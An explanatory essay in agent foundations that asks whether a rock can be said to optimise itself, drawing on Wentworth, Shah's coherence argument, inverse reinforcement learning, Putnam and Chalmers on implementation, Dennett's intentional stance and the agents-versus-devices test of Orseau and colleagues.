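# Can a rock count as optimising itself? Self-directed optimisation and optimisation of the outside world

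## The rock example and the terms it needs

Agent foundations is a field that tries to state exactly what agents, goals and decisions are. Its researchers use the word optimisation to mean steering some part of the world into a small set of states that rank high in an ordering. A gardener who keeps a lawn short optimises in this sense, and so, on most accounts, does a thermostat that holds a room near 20 °C. The field has no accepted formal definition of optimisation, as *Defining optimization* from Dovetail, a research group that works on the question, acknowledges. One difficulty is that the obvious definitions include objects that hardly anyone would call optimisers, and a rock is the plainest example. Whatever the rock does, an observer can say afterwards that this was its goal, and on that description the rock always achieves its goal.

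The worry dates back to at least 1943, when Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics. They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful, pointing out that a roulette wheel is designed so that its movements have no purpose, and that a clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition.

A definition of optimisation that excludes rocks is useful because most systems do not steer the world around them, and a term that applied to every object could not distinguish the ones that do. Dovetail is interested in powerful AI systems, whose danger it attributes to their ability to strongly optimise their environment.

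### Wentworth's rock and the messy room

The current form of the rock example comes from John Wentworth, who writes on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth. *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) starts from a causal model, a graph in which the nodes are variables and the arrows are direct influences. A cut through the graph separates an agent from its environment. Arrows that cross the cut into the agent are observations, and arrows that cross out of it are actions.

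Wentworth finds several problems with this picture. Hair and skin constantly bump into air molecules, but few people would call those bumps actions. The cut can also move, since a driver may identify with the car as well as the body. Finally, anyone can draw the cut around a rock and say that it optimises "the actions", meaning that the rock "wants" to do "whatever it is that the rock in fact does". Wentworth proposes counting only systems that optimise something far away from themselves, with many causal steps in between.

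A commenter called Bird Concept doubted that the argument captured the reason a rock is not an optimiser, and suggested another. When a human is put in a messy room, the room is sometimes cleaner afterwards, and when a child is given a bowl of sweets, the sweets soon disappear. Neither change was likely without the person. On this view, an optimiser is something that makes a small set of the possible states of other systems much more probable when it interacts with them. A rock does not qualify, because putting one in the room leaves the probabilities of the room's future states roughly unchanged.

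Wentworth agreed and called this the same intuition as optimisation at a distance. Wentworth also conceded that one can arguably read a rock as optimising itself, but said that this is not an interesting kind of optimisation and that the rock optimises nothing outside itself.

The agreement was perhaps a little quick. Bird Concept compares a room that contains the system with the same room without it, whereas Wentworth asks how far the target is from the system. Both tests give the expected answer for the rock and the human, but they give different answers for a machine in a sealed box that only repairs its own circuits. The room outside is the same with or without the box, so Bird Concept's test puts the machine with the rock. Yet Wentworth says elsewhere in the thread that a system's own future state is far away from its present decisions, and by that standard the machine has a distant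 target. Much therefore depends on what "itself" means in the concession about the rock, and clarifying that requires a few terms.

### System, boundary and action

A one-kilogram rock sits on the floor of a living room, and a thermostat on the wall switches the boiler on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. The system is the object being judged, which can be either the rock or the thermostat. The boundary is the line an observer draws between the system and its environment.

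The obvious boundary for the rock is its surface, but the thermostat's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. If an observer draws it around the sensor and the switch, the system's output is an electrical signal, and the boiler's heat is produced in the environment. If the boundary also includes the boiler, the system's output is heat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, hold that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that the choice between them can change important quantities. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, in which the stick can be placed on either side of the boundary.

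The same freedom applies to rocks. Another commenter on Wentworth's post, aysja, imagined a human who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. Is the pair an optimiser? Wentworth answered that some boundaries are clearly more natural than others, but that he had not tried to say which in the post. In this case, substituting each part helps to decide where the boundary belongs. The arrangement would work much as before if a die replaced the rock, but nobody would press the buttons if a second rock replaced the human.

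An action is any influence that crosses the system's boundary into the environment. This is close to what Rosenblueth and colleagues meant by output, which was any change an object produces in its surroundings. Under this broad definition the rock acts all the time, so complete inactivity is not what disqualifies it as an optimiser. It presses on the floor with a force of about 10 newtons and it reflects light. If somebody brings it in from a sunny terrace and it is 10 °C warmer than the room, it gives off roughly 8,000 joules as it cools, which would warm the air in a room of 50 cubic metres by about 0.13 °C if no heat escaped.

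The 1943 paper went further and defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950) remarked in a note to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that a static object then shows behaviour whenever the things around it move. By this definition, a rock that stays still in a flowing stream is behaving. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already recognised that the term was too broad to be useful by itself, and they narrowed it according to where the energy comes from. In active behaviour, the object supplies energy. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or the object only controls energy that stays outside it.

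That definition would make the rock passive, but read literally, it would also make a thermostat passive, because a thermostat without its boiler also controls energy that remains outside it. It seems better to accept that the rock has actions and to look elsewhere for the difference between it and the thermostat.

### Policy

A policy is the rule that gives a system's action for each history of inputs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write it as a function that takes all past observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The thermostat's policy is to switch the boiler on below 19 °C, switch it off above 21 °C, and leave it as it is in between. This policy needs the history and not just the current reading, because at 20 °C the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last.

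The rock has a policy too, and its actions depend quite reliably on its inputs. With nothing on top of it, it pushes down on the floor with 10 newtons. Under a two-kilogram pile of books, it pushes down with 30.

A policy also covers histories that never occur. The thermostat has a definite response to a reading of 5 °C even in a house that never falls below 17 °C, so no record of its past behaviour there would contain that response. On judging agency from behaviour alone, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the related point that outside constraints may stop a system from doing what it otherwise could.

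The same paper discusses the thermostat, a classic disputed case. Most people would not want to call it a true agent because it merely reacts. But Orseau and colleagues report that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, his strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They add that it is a borderline case because "If the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The thermostat is a useful comparison for the rock because telling those two apart takes a more precise test than telling a rock from a human.

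### Ordering, utility function and target

Saying that a system steers towards high-ranking states requires a ranking, which decision theorists call a preference ordering. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this ordering must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The encyclopedia treats preference as a judgement made by someone who can deliberate, which neither the rock nor the thermostat can do.

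Optimisation does not require a judgement about which states are good. Alex Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* ranks a system's states in a single order but does not call the ranking a preference, because that word suggests an agent with the ranking in mind. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* gives the example of a ball that optimises by rolling down a hill, without feeling good about it. For the thermostat, the natural ordering ranks states of the room by how close they are to 20 °C. For the rock, an observer can rank its actual resting place first and all other places equal last. This ordering is complete and transitive, so it is formally valid.

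A utility function turns the ordering into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes that the system supposedly wants more. A function u represents an ordering if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when B ranks at least as high as A. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. For the thermostat, we can use u(T) = −|T − 20|, where T is the room temperature in °C. This gives 0 at 20 °C, −1 at 19 °C and −2 at 18 °C.

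The function −(T − 20)² puts the temperatures in the same order, so the two functions are interchangeable when only the order matters. When outcomes are uncertain, they can rank them differently. For example, the first function gives an average of −1 to both a certain 19 °C and a coin toss between 20 °C and 18 °C, but the second gives −1 to the certain outcome and an average of −2 to the toss. Ranking gambles therefore requires a utility function in which the size of the differences between values matters, as well as their order.

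Orseau and colleagues define a utility function that assigns a value to the whole history of a system, including the system's own actions. The mathematics allows an observer to give certain actions the highest value whatever their effects. A rock can therefore count as an optimiser, because an observer who has watched what it does can always write down a copied goal, "do whatever the rock in fact does".

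Abel and colleagues offer two more goals for a rock, rolling down a hill and convincing all observers that it is a rock, and ask what makes them meaningless. They think that only a further principle can settle this, and that the observer chooses the principle. Daniel Filan, whose *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* collects counterexamples to simple definitions, takes the opposite view, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. If Abel and colleagues are right, the case for excluding the rock is only as good as the reasons for the principle that excludes it, though this doesn't make all principles equally good.

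Finally, the target is the variable or set of states that the system is supposed to optimise. The thermostat's target is the air temperature, or the set of room states between 19 °C and 21 °C. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses the term differently. Flint's "target configuration set" belongs to a whole physical system, builders and bricks together, and Flint does not assume that one can say which part does the optimising. The smaller the target's share of the possible outcomes, the more bits of optimisation it takes to hit it. This logarithmic scale goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). A conspicuous effect is not necessarily a target. The child in Bird Concept's example empties the bowl, but presumably wants to eat the sweets and does not care about the bowl.

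### Three things "the rock optimises itself" can mean

In Wentworth's original version, the target is the rock's actions, such as pressing on the floor, giving off heat and reflecting light. If someone splits the rock with a hammer, the observer says that splitting was its goal. No event could count as a failure, because the observer always copies the goal from the behaviour.

A different claim is that the rock optimises its present state, meaning its position, shape and temperature. Whether the rock can fail at this depends on when the observer writes the state down. If the observer updates the description at every moment, this is another goal that cannot fail. But a description written at noon, such as "in one piece, by the door, at 20 °C", no longer holds if someone breaks the rock with a hammer at one o'clock or carries it into the garden. Until something like that happens, the rock scores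 almost perfectly, while the thermostat scores badly because its switch opens and closes all day. This suggests that the score probably measures stillness rather than optimisation.

The remaining possibility is that the rock optimises its own continued existence. ryan_b proposed this in a comment on Wentworth's post, after recalling a story about a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. ryan_b could not find the source again. In the story, von Neumann treats evolution as a universal principle and replaces "have many descendants" with "propagate your information into the future". By that standard atoms do extremely well, because most are very stable. By the same reasoning, the rock optimises for being a rock in the future, and interacting little with its environment is probably a good way to do that.

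This version is harder to dismiss because the goal is fixed in advance and the rock could fail to meet it. Moving the rock to the garden would not make it fail, but putting it through a stone crusher would. Objecting that the target is the rock itself is not enough. Wentworth says that humans and bacteria also optimise their own future states, so a rule against such targets would exclude them as well as the rock.

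Each of the three claims therefore needs a different test. Requiring that a goal could in principle go unmet rules out the claim about actions, but not the claim about survival. An observer can test the claim about the rock's present state by moving the rock and watching whether it returns, at least if they wrote that state down beforehand. To test the claim about survival, they have to find out whether anything the rock does keeps it in existence, or whether granite is just slow to wear away.

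## Why a goal copied from behaviour says nothing

The claim that a rock optimises its own actions rests on a construction that works for any object. Let π be the object's policy, h a history of inputs and a an action. The observer defines a utility function u, where u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h) and u(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The object always takes the only action that scores 1, so π maximises u, and any other policy scores lower wherever it departs from π. For the rock, u assigns 1 to pressing on the floor with 10 newtons when nothing lies on top, 1 to pressing with 30 newtons under the two-kilogram pile of books, and 0 to any other force in either case.

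Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) and notes that it had appeared before. If the observer adds up the scores over a single run, a policy that differs from π only at histories that never arise gets the same total as π. Actions that end the run cause a worse problem, because a policy that departs from π can then score higher than π. Suppose a machine could run for ten steps but π switches it off at the third, for a total of 3 points. A policy that keeps the machine on at step three and follows π from then on gets 2 points before the departure and 7 after it, for a total of 9. The observer can fix this by giving 0 at every step after a departure from π, which cuts the second policy's total to 2.

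Random behaviour is an exception. If a policy tosses a coin between two actions, any function that makes the toss optimal must value both actions equally, so always choosing one of them is also optimal. This exception doesn't exclude the rock, which responds the same way every time.

### The count of bits

A simplified controller reads only three temperatures, 18, 20 and 22 °C, and at each reading turns the boiler on or leaves it off. It has no memory, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. A simple thermostat turns the boiler on at 18 °C and leaves it off at 20 and 22 °C. If the rock replaces the thermostat, the circuit never closes, so the rock's policy is off at all three readings.

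Suppose the observer starts by treating the eight policies as equally likely. A statement true of k of them then conveys log₂(8/k) bits.

| Statement about the controller | Policies that fit | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises some utility function over its actions | 8 | 0 |
| It keeps the room near 20 °C | 2 | 2 |
| It maximises the function copied from "off, off, off" | 1 | 3 |

Each of the eight policies has its own copied function, so "it maximises some utility function over its actions" is true whichever policy the controller has. Naming the specific function picks out one policy in eight, which takes 3 bits. Describing the rock's behaviour in full as "off, off, off" also takes 3 bits, so the function adds no information to that description. The observer had to know the behaviour before writing the function down.

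The same is true of more complicated behaviour. With n histories and m actions there are mⁿ policies and as many goals copied from them, so it takes n log₂ m bits to specify either the behaviour or the goal. With twenty histories and two actions, on and off, there are 1,048,576 policies, and either one takes 20 bits.

To keep the room near 20 °C, the controller must be on at 18 °C and off at 22 °C, and may be either at 20 °C, provided that the boiler warms the room and the room cools without it. The thermostat meets these requirements, but the rock does not. Functions copied from the two objects' behaviour cannot show which is the better optimiser, because each object scores 3 out of 3 under its own function and 2 out of 3 under the other's.

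### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

The economist Robin Hanson raised the general difficulty in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization*. He wrote that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences unless we have a narrow enough prior on the space of possible preferences, meaning the probabilities we assign to them before seeing the evidence.

The controller shows why the prior matters. Suppose an observer gives each of the eight copied functions a probability of 1/8, then sees the controller stay off at 18 °C and 20 °C. Two functions remain, one rewarding "on" at 22 °C and the other rewarding "off". They are equally probable, so the observer has learned nothing about what the controller will do at 22 °C. Suppose instead that the observer considers only three goals: heating the room as much as possible, holding it near 20 °C, and burning no fuel. Seeing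 the controller stay off at 18 °C rules out the first two, so the observer can predict that it will also stay off at 20 °C and 22 °C.

That prediction is correct for the rock, so the rock would count as saving fuel. A narrow prior can make a goal informative, but it may still be strange to attribute that goal to the object.

Hanson added that the difficulty does not seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky answered that a belief about preferences is worth holding when it makes some outcomes more surprising than others. A commenter called Caledonian offered another explanation, which was that people already have complex models of what intelligent beings should prefer, based on their own preferences. Caledonian argued that people would have to justify applying those limits to alien or artificial minds. The same presumably goes for rocks, since knowing what people want gives us little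 idea of what a rock would want.

This difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from observed behaviour the reward function that the behaviour maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. At every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every action then leads to zero reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, calls such solutions silly, but they are mathematically valid.

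The zero reward is even less informative than the copied function. The copied function has a unique maximiser, so anyone who knows the function can work out the controller's behaviour. Under the zero reward, all eight of the controller's policies tie, so knowing that the controller maximises it doesn't help predict what the controller will do.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the rewards that fit. They favoured functions with small rewards and functions under which the observed action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. This eliminates the zero reward, but it would not by itself eliminate copied goals. Rewards attach to states in their basic setting, but if they could attach to actions, the copied function would easily meet the margin criterion, because the observed action beats every alternative at every state.

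Watching the same behaviour for longer does not solve the problem either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They offer a solution for agents that get a bonus for randomising, whose choice frequencies show how strongly they favour each action. Even then, the observer must see behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for future rewards, and can recover the reward only up to a constant.

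### Shah's argument and the replies to it

Shah applied the construction to an argument about advanced AI. Coherence arguments aim to show that an agent must either act as if it maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, or follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and does better in at least one situation. A very capable agent would presumably avoid dominated strategies, so it should look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people concluded that such an agent would pursue goals, and so would be dangerous if its goal were slightly wrong.

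Shah objected to the last step because a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories, including the policies of a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Shah gives these as examples of policies that are not goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this much, since any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

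Suppose we define an agent's preferences by how it would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. Shah points out that this definition could also apply to a thermostat or a rock. Excluding the rock because it doesn't choose anything would require a sense of "choosing" that covers an AI but not a rock, and it is unclear what that sense would be.

The underlying mathematics is still not trivial. Most axioms of the best-known coherence result, the theorem of John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, concern gambles. In a deterministic world without gambles, transitivity is almost the only requirement left, and an observer can satisfy it by ranking the history that happened above those that did not. Shah accepts that the theorem can be more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world instead of whole histories, but sees no reason to assume that an AI's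 utility function would be limited to snapshots.

The limit does exclude some behaviour. Suppose a robot pays a coin to go from the kitchen to the hall, another to go from the hall to the bedroom, and a third to return to the kitchen. If we assume that it would rather keep its coins, it must prefer the hall to the kitchen, the bedroom to the hall and the kitchen to the bedroom. No utility function over rooms can represent these preferences, but a function over histories can represent the behaviour by giving the highest value to going round in circles. The rock passes even the stricter test, because staying where it is maximises a function that gives 1 to its resting place and 0 to everywhere else.

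In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez replies that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses a connection. Any object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to its actual effects, but not every object is worth modelling as a maximiser, so learning that a system is worth modelling that way tells us something. This seems right, but it changes the question from whether a suitable function exists to whether the function is useful. A copied goal is of little use, because it is never shorter or more predictive than the behaviour the observer copied it from.

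Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence depends on a system's behaviour together with internal features such as its preferences and beliefs, so behaviour is not coherent just because an observer can rationalise it. Grace also argued that a system with weak or conflicting goals has a reason to make them consistent, which pushes it towards stronger goals. In the discussion that followed, Shah agreed that this makes sense for a system that already cares about something, but said the weak step was inferring that an intelligent system cares about anything at all.

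Grace thought the push probably does not exist where there is no goal-directedness to begin with. The rock would have none, so Grace's reply does not make it an optimiser. The reply also depends on identifying a system's preferences from something other than its behaviour, because otherwise the goal copied from that behaviour would count as one of its preferences.

The coherence argument needs a theorem showing that agents who cannot be represented as expected utility maximisers are liable to follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley attacks the argument at an earlier step by denying that any such theorem exists. But if outcomes can be whole histories, a goal copied from behaviour represents every deterministic policy as maximising expected utility. The claim about dominated strategies is then trivially true of these policies, because none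 of them lacks a representation. The claim is worth proving or denying only if we restrict what counts as an outcome.

### Uninformative does not mean false

The fact that a goal copied from the rock's behaviour fits the rock does not show that the rock has no goal. Anyone who knew what a person would do in every situation could write down the same kind of function for that person. If such a fit proved that an object had no real goal, people would have no goals either.

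Suppose somebody thinks there is a 1% chance that the rock has a goal in some richer sense, and then learns that it maximises a function copied from its behaviour. This was certain to be true whether or not the rock had a goal, so it is not evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 1%. For the same reason, somebody who is 99% sure that a gardener has goals should stay at 99% after learning the same fact about the gardener.

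We need another premise to conclude that the rock has no goal from the fact that attributing the copied goal to it excludes nothing. Requiring that a goal could in principle go unmet is too weak, because it rules out the copied goal but not goals such as "remain in one piece" or "burn no fuel".

A stronger premise could rule these out too, perhaps by requiring something about the inside of the object or about how it came to behave as it does. Shah does not supply one, deliberately leaving "goal-directed" to fuzzy intuition and counting the twitching robot as having no goals because it seems to have none. Abel and colleagues hold that the observer has to choose the principle that makes a goal meaningful, so they would not expect the construction to settle the matter. It is therefore safe to conclude only that anybody who thinks the rock has a goal will need evidence other than its fit to a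 copied function.

### Rocks, walls and computation

Philosophers of mind have had a very similar argument about computers. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. If the proof works, a rock runs every such machine. Anyone who believes that running the right program is enough for having a mind would then have to say that a rock has a mind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and answers it.

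Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and picks an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Ordinary objects are open to outside influences that change from moment to moment, so Putnam assumes that they are never in the same total physical state twice. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own collection of physical states. Putnam labels the collections for the odd-numbered minutes A and those for the even-numbered minutes B, so the rock passes through the sequence ABABABA. John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in 1990, that a wall implements the WordStar word processor under the right interpretation.

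The labels play the same role here as the copied function does for goals. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label seven minutes with two letters, so choosing one takes 7 bits, as many as it takes to state a sequence of seven As and Bs. In *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009), John Norton describes a similar guess, that the map from the rock to the computation would have to be as richly structured as a computer.

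Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched the rock only to a trace of the automaton, which is the list of states it goes through on one occasion. Implementing the automaton takes much more, because its rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. If the system were in state A, it would move to state B, however it had got into A. Putnam's labels come from a single run under a single set of conditions, and a slight knock at 12:03 might have put the rock into a state with no label. An automaton may also have rules that a given run never uses, such as a rule that takes C to D, and nothing in the rock need correspond to them. Chalmers does not rely on the complaint that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural, because it is hard to find an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

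Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it is in). Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Chalmers proves that any such object implements every automaton that takes no inputs, including the transitions that never happen, because the observer can match unused positions of the dial to unused states.

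The trick is harder when the machine takes inputs, because the object must then respond properly to inputs it never received. But it still works if the object has a dial and also keeps a record of its inputs. Such a device, even if it always outputs zero, implements a machine that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless, a result Chalmers calls counterintuitive.

Chalmers's solution is to describe a state as a list of components, each in its own region of the object and each able to vary independently of the others. An after-the-fact labelling then works only if every component registers the previous state of all the others. A system with three components would have to triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. This rules out rocks and walls, though he admits that false implementations are still conceivable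 in impossibly large systems and that the definition needs more work.

Not everyone accepts that unrealised transitions matter so much. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relies on the claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. Bishop argues that if running that program produces experience, then the same experience should be present in every open system.

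### How far Chalmers's reply carries over to goals

Putnam's claim that a rock implements every automaton is stronger than the claim about copied goals, which is only that every object maximises some utility function. A rock does not maximise every utility function. For example, a rock in the thermostat's place would leave the heating off at 18 °C, so it would not maximise a function that rewards keeping the room near 20 °C.

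An observer could make a claim as strong as Putnam's by relabelling what the rock does. The observer would take a thermostat's log for one day and label the rock's physical state at each minute "on" or "off" to match. Under these labels, the rock switched on and off at all the right times. Chalmers's reply answers this well, because on a colder day the thermostat would have switched on more often, and nothing guarantees that the rock's labels would have changed to match.

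The same reply applies to a goal copied from a record of behaviour. If a house stayed at 20 °C all week, the record covers only one of the controller's three possible readings. Four of the eight possible policies fit that record, including the rock's and the thermostat's. A function copied from the record assigns no values at 18 or 22 °C, so it has the same flaw as Putnam's labels.

However, the original construction copies the goal from the policy, and a policy already covers histories that never occur. The rock would stay off at 18 °C and at 22 °C, and its copied function would reward it for doing so. The copied goal therefore fits the rock in every case that Chalmers could ask about. His requirement rules out goals copied from a record but not goals copied from a complete policy. An observer cannot change an automaton's rules to suit the rock, whereas the copied goal consists only of the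 rock's own rules.

The difference between finding some description that fits and checking a particular one does carry over from computation to optimisation. Chalmers grants that every system implements a trivial automaton with a single state, but insists that whether a system implements a given complex automaton is an objective question. Similarly, every object maximises the zero function, but once somebody has fixed a function and said what counts as an action, whether the object maximises it no longer depends on the observer. The object may still maximise more than one function. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that, on the available theories of implementation, a single system could implement several complex automata at once, and a thermostat that holds a room near 20 °C also keeps the pipes from freezing.

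Chalmers proposes the requirement of separate components only for computation, but it might be useful for goals too. Many thermostats have a dial for the desired temperature, and turning it from 20 to 17 °C changes when the boiler comes on without changing the sensor or the switch. The rock has no such part. Its copied function exists only in the observer's notes, and crossing it out would not change how hard the rock presses on the floor. Shah similarly expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be relatively simple. Still, an adjustable part can hardly be necessary for optimisation, because a thermostat permanently set to 20 °C at the factory keeps the room just as warm.

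## Testing whether a goal improves prediction

A copied goal is useless because it adds nothing to what the observer already knows. The obvious remedy is to attribute a goal to an object only if doing so predicts the object's behaviour better, or describes it more briefly, than a mechanical account does. An observer can apply this test to a person, a thermostat or a rock without looking inside it.

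### Dennett's lectern

The test grew out of Dennett's work on the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to use this stance. The observer works out which beliefs and desires the object ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the object's physical make-up and the laws of nature, and the design stance, in which the observer assumes that the object will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

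The intentional stance can help predict the behaviour of things other than people. We can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if it "sees" that it would lose a rook by doing so, and that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. The stance even works to some extent for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and this description was a good enough guide to protecting a water pump.

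Dennett then asks whether the stance fails for any object. We could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. If a correct prediction were enough, the lectern and everything else would have beliefs and desires.

Dennett's main reason for denying that a lectern has beliefs and desires is that attributing them gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same is true of the rock on the living-room floor. Everyone expects to find it there tomorrow, whether or not they think it wants to lie there. The test is therefore how much attributing a goal improves on the predictions the observer could make without it.

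The test's result depends on the observer's abilities. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict an animal or a computer, but an engineer who understands a thermostat can predict it without taking that stance. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if a creature had beliefs from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Later versions of the test have the same problem.

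### The length of the message

*Measuring Optimization Power* restates the test in terms of description length. Yudkowsky uses minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that prefers whichever account lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed for the account itself. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the rest of the message by more than it adds. If 30 coin tosses land in a random-looking order, we have no reason to posit a mind that wanted exactly that order, because stating its goal means stating all 30 results, which saves nothing.

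A coin that always lands heads is harder to exclude this way, because "the coin always wants to come up heads" describes any number of tosses in one short sentence. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that no better description makes talk of optimisation unnecessary. "The coin always comes up heads" is such a description, so the coin fails. The rock fails for the same reason, since "it wants to stay by the door" is no shorter than "it stays by the door" and predicts nothing more.

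Yudkowsky expects a goal to predict better than a mechanical explanation when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Suppose that visitors open windows, cook and leave doors ajar throughout a winter day. Nobody can predict the room temperature at every minute, but anyone who knows the thermostat's target can predict that it will usually be near 20 °C. Someone who knows the switching rule and the house could reach the same conclusion, so the thermostat is a borderline case. The rock's intermediate steps are as easy to predict as the outcome, so assigning it a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

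Yudkowsky had given much the same answer to Hanson's objection about the need for a narrow prior. He said we should believe that a system is optimising exactly when describing its preferences would help shorten a message about it. He added that most things we usefully describe as optimisers have preferences that stay stable across repeated observations, and that things of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences. He thought that expecting such stability was enough of a prior to deal with aliens or evolution.

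Requiring a stable preference doesn't exclude the rock, though. A rock that has lain in one place for a thousand years has a very stable "preference" for staying there, and other rocks share it. The only thing that counts against the rock is that a plain mechanical description predicts its behaviour at least as well as a goal does.

The length of a message also depends on the code that the sender and receiver have agreed on. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, considers six pictures, each made up of 900 black or white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if it shows regular bars, the sender can save space by describing the bars ("ten black, ten white") and listing any exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter would save nothing, because a general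 system would need a name for every possible picture, and the longest names would take 900 bits.

A copied goal, like one of these names, looks short only if the observer adds it to the code after seeing the behaviour.

In practice, the observer usually has to infer the preferences from the same behaviour that they are supposed to explain. *Measuring Optimization Power* counts some of the evidence as used up in establishing that there is an optimiser, identifying its preferences and judging its power. The attribution is worthwhile only if the remaining evidence fits it well enough to make up for the evidence already used.

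One commenter on the post objected to judging an outcome only by how improbable it would be without an optimiser, because it might also be improbable with one. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits of optimisation. An outcome worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. The observer needs to know how probable the outcome is both with and without an optimiser.

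### Devices and agents in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues turn the test into a calculation that compares both probabilities. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function that it optimises. The observer does not know which rule or which goal is the right one, so the method averages over many of each. The device mixture, M_d, is the probability that the rules give to the observed outputs, averaged according to how plausible each rule was beforehand. The agent mixture, M_g, is the same average over goals. If devices and agents are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

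P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Long stretches of behaviour have tiny probabilities under either mixture, so the paper reports their negative natural logarithms, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower number means a better description, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Two of their informal examples show what the method is meant to capture. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain that shape. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play at a high level just by reacting to the board position. A mechanical description of this network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore still be easier to describe as an agent than as a mechanism.

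In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right, but walls block it. If the triangle is modelled as a device, its next move depends on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and on its last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts, and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. If it is modelled as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The basic version of the method averages over every ε from 0 to 1, so the agent does not have to be perfect.

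| Behaviour of the triangle | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
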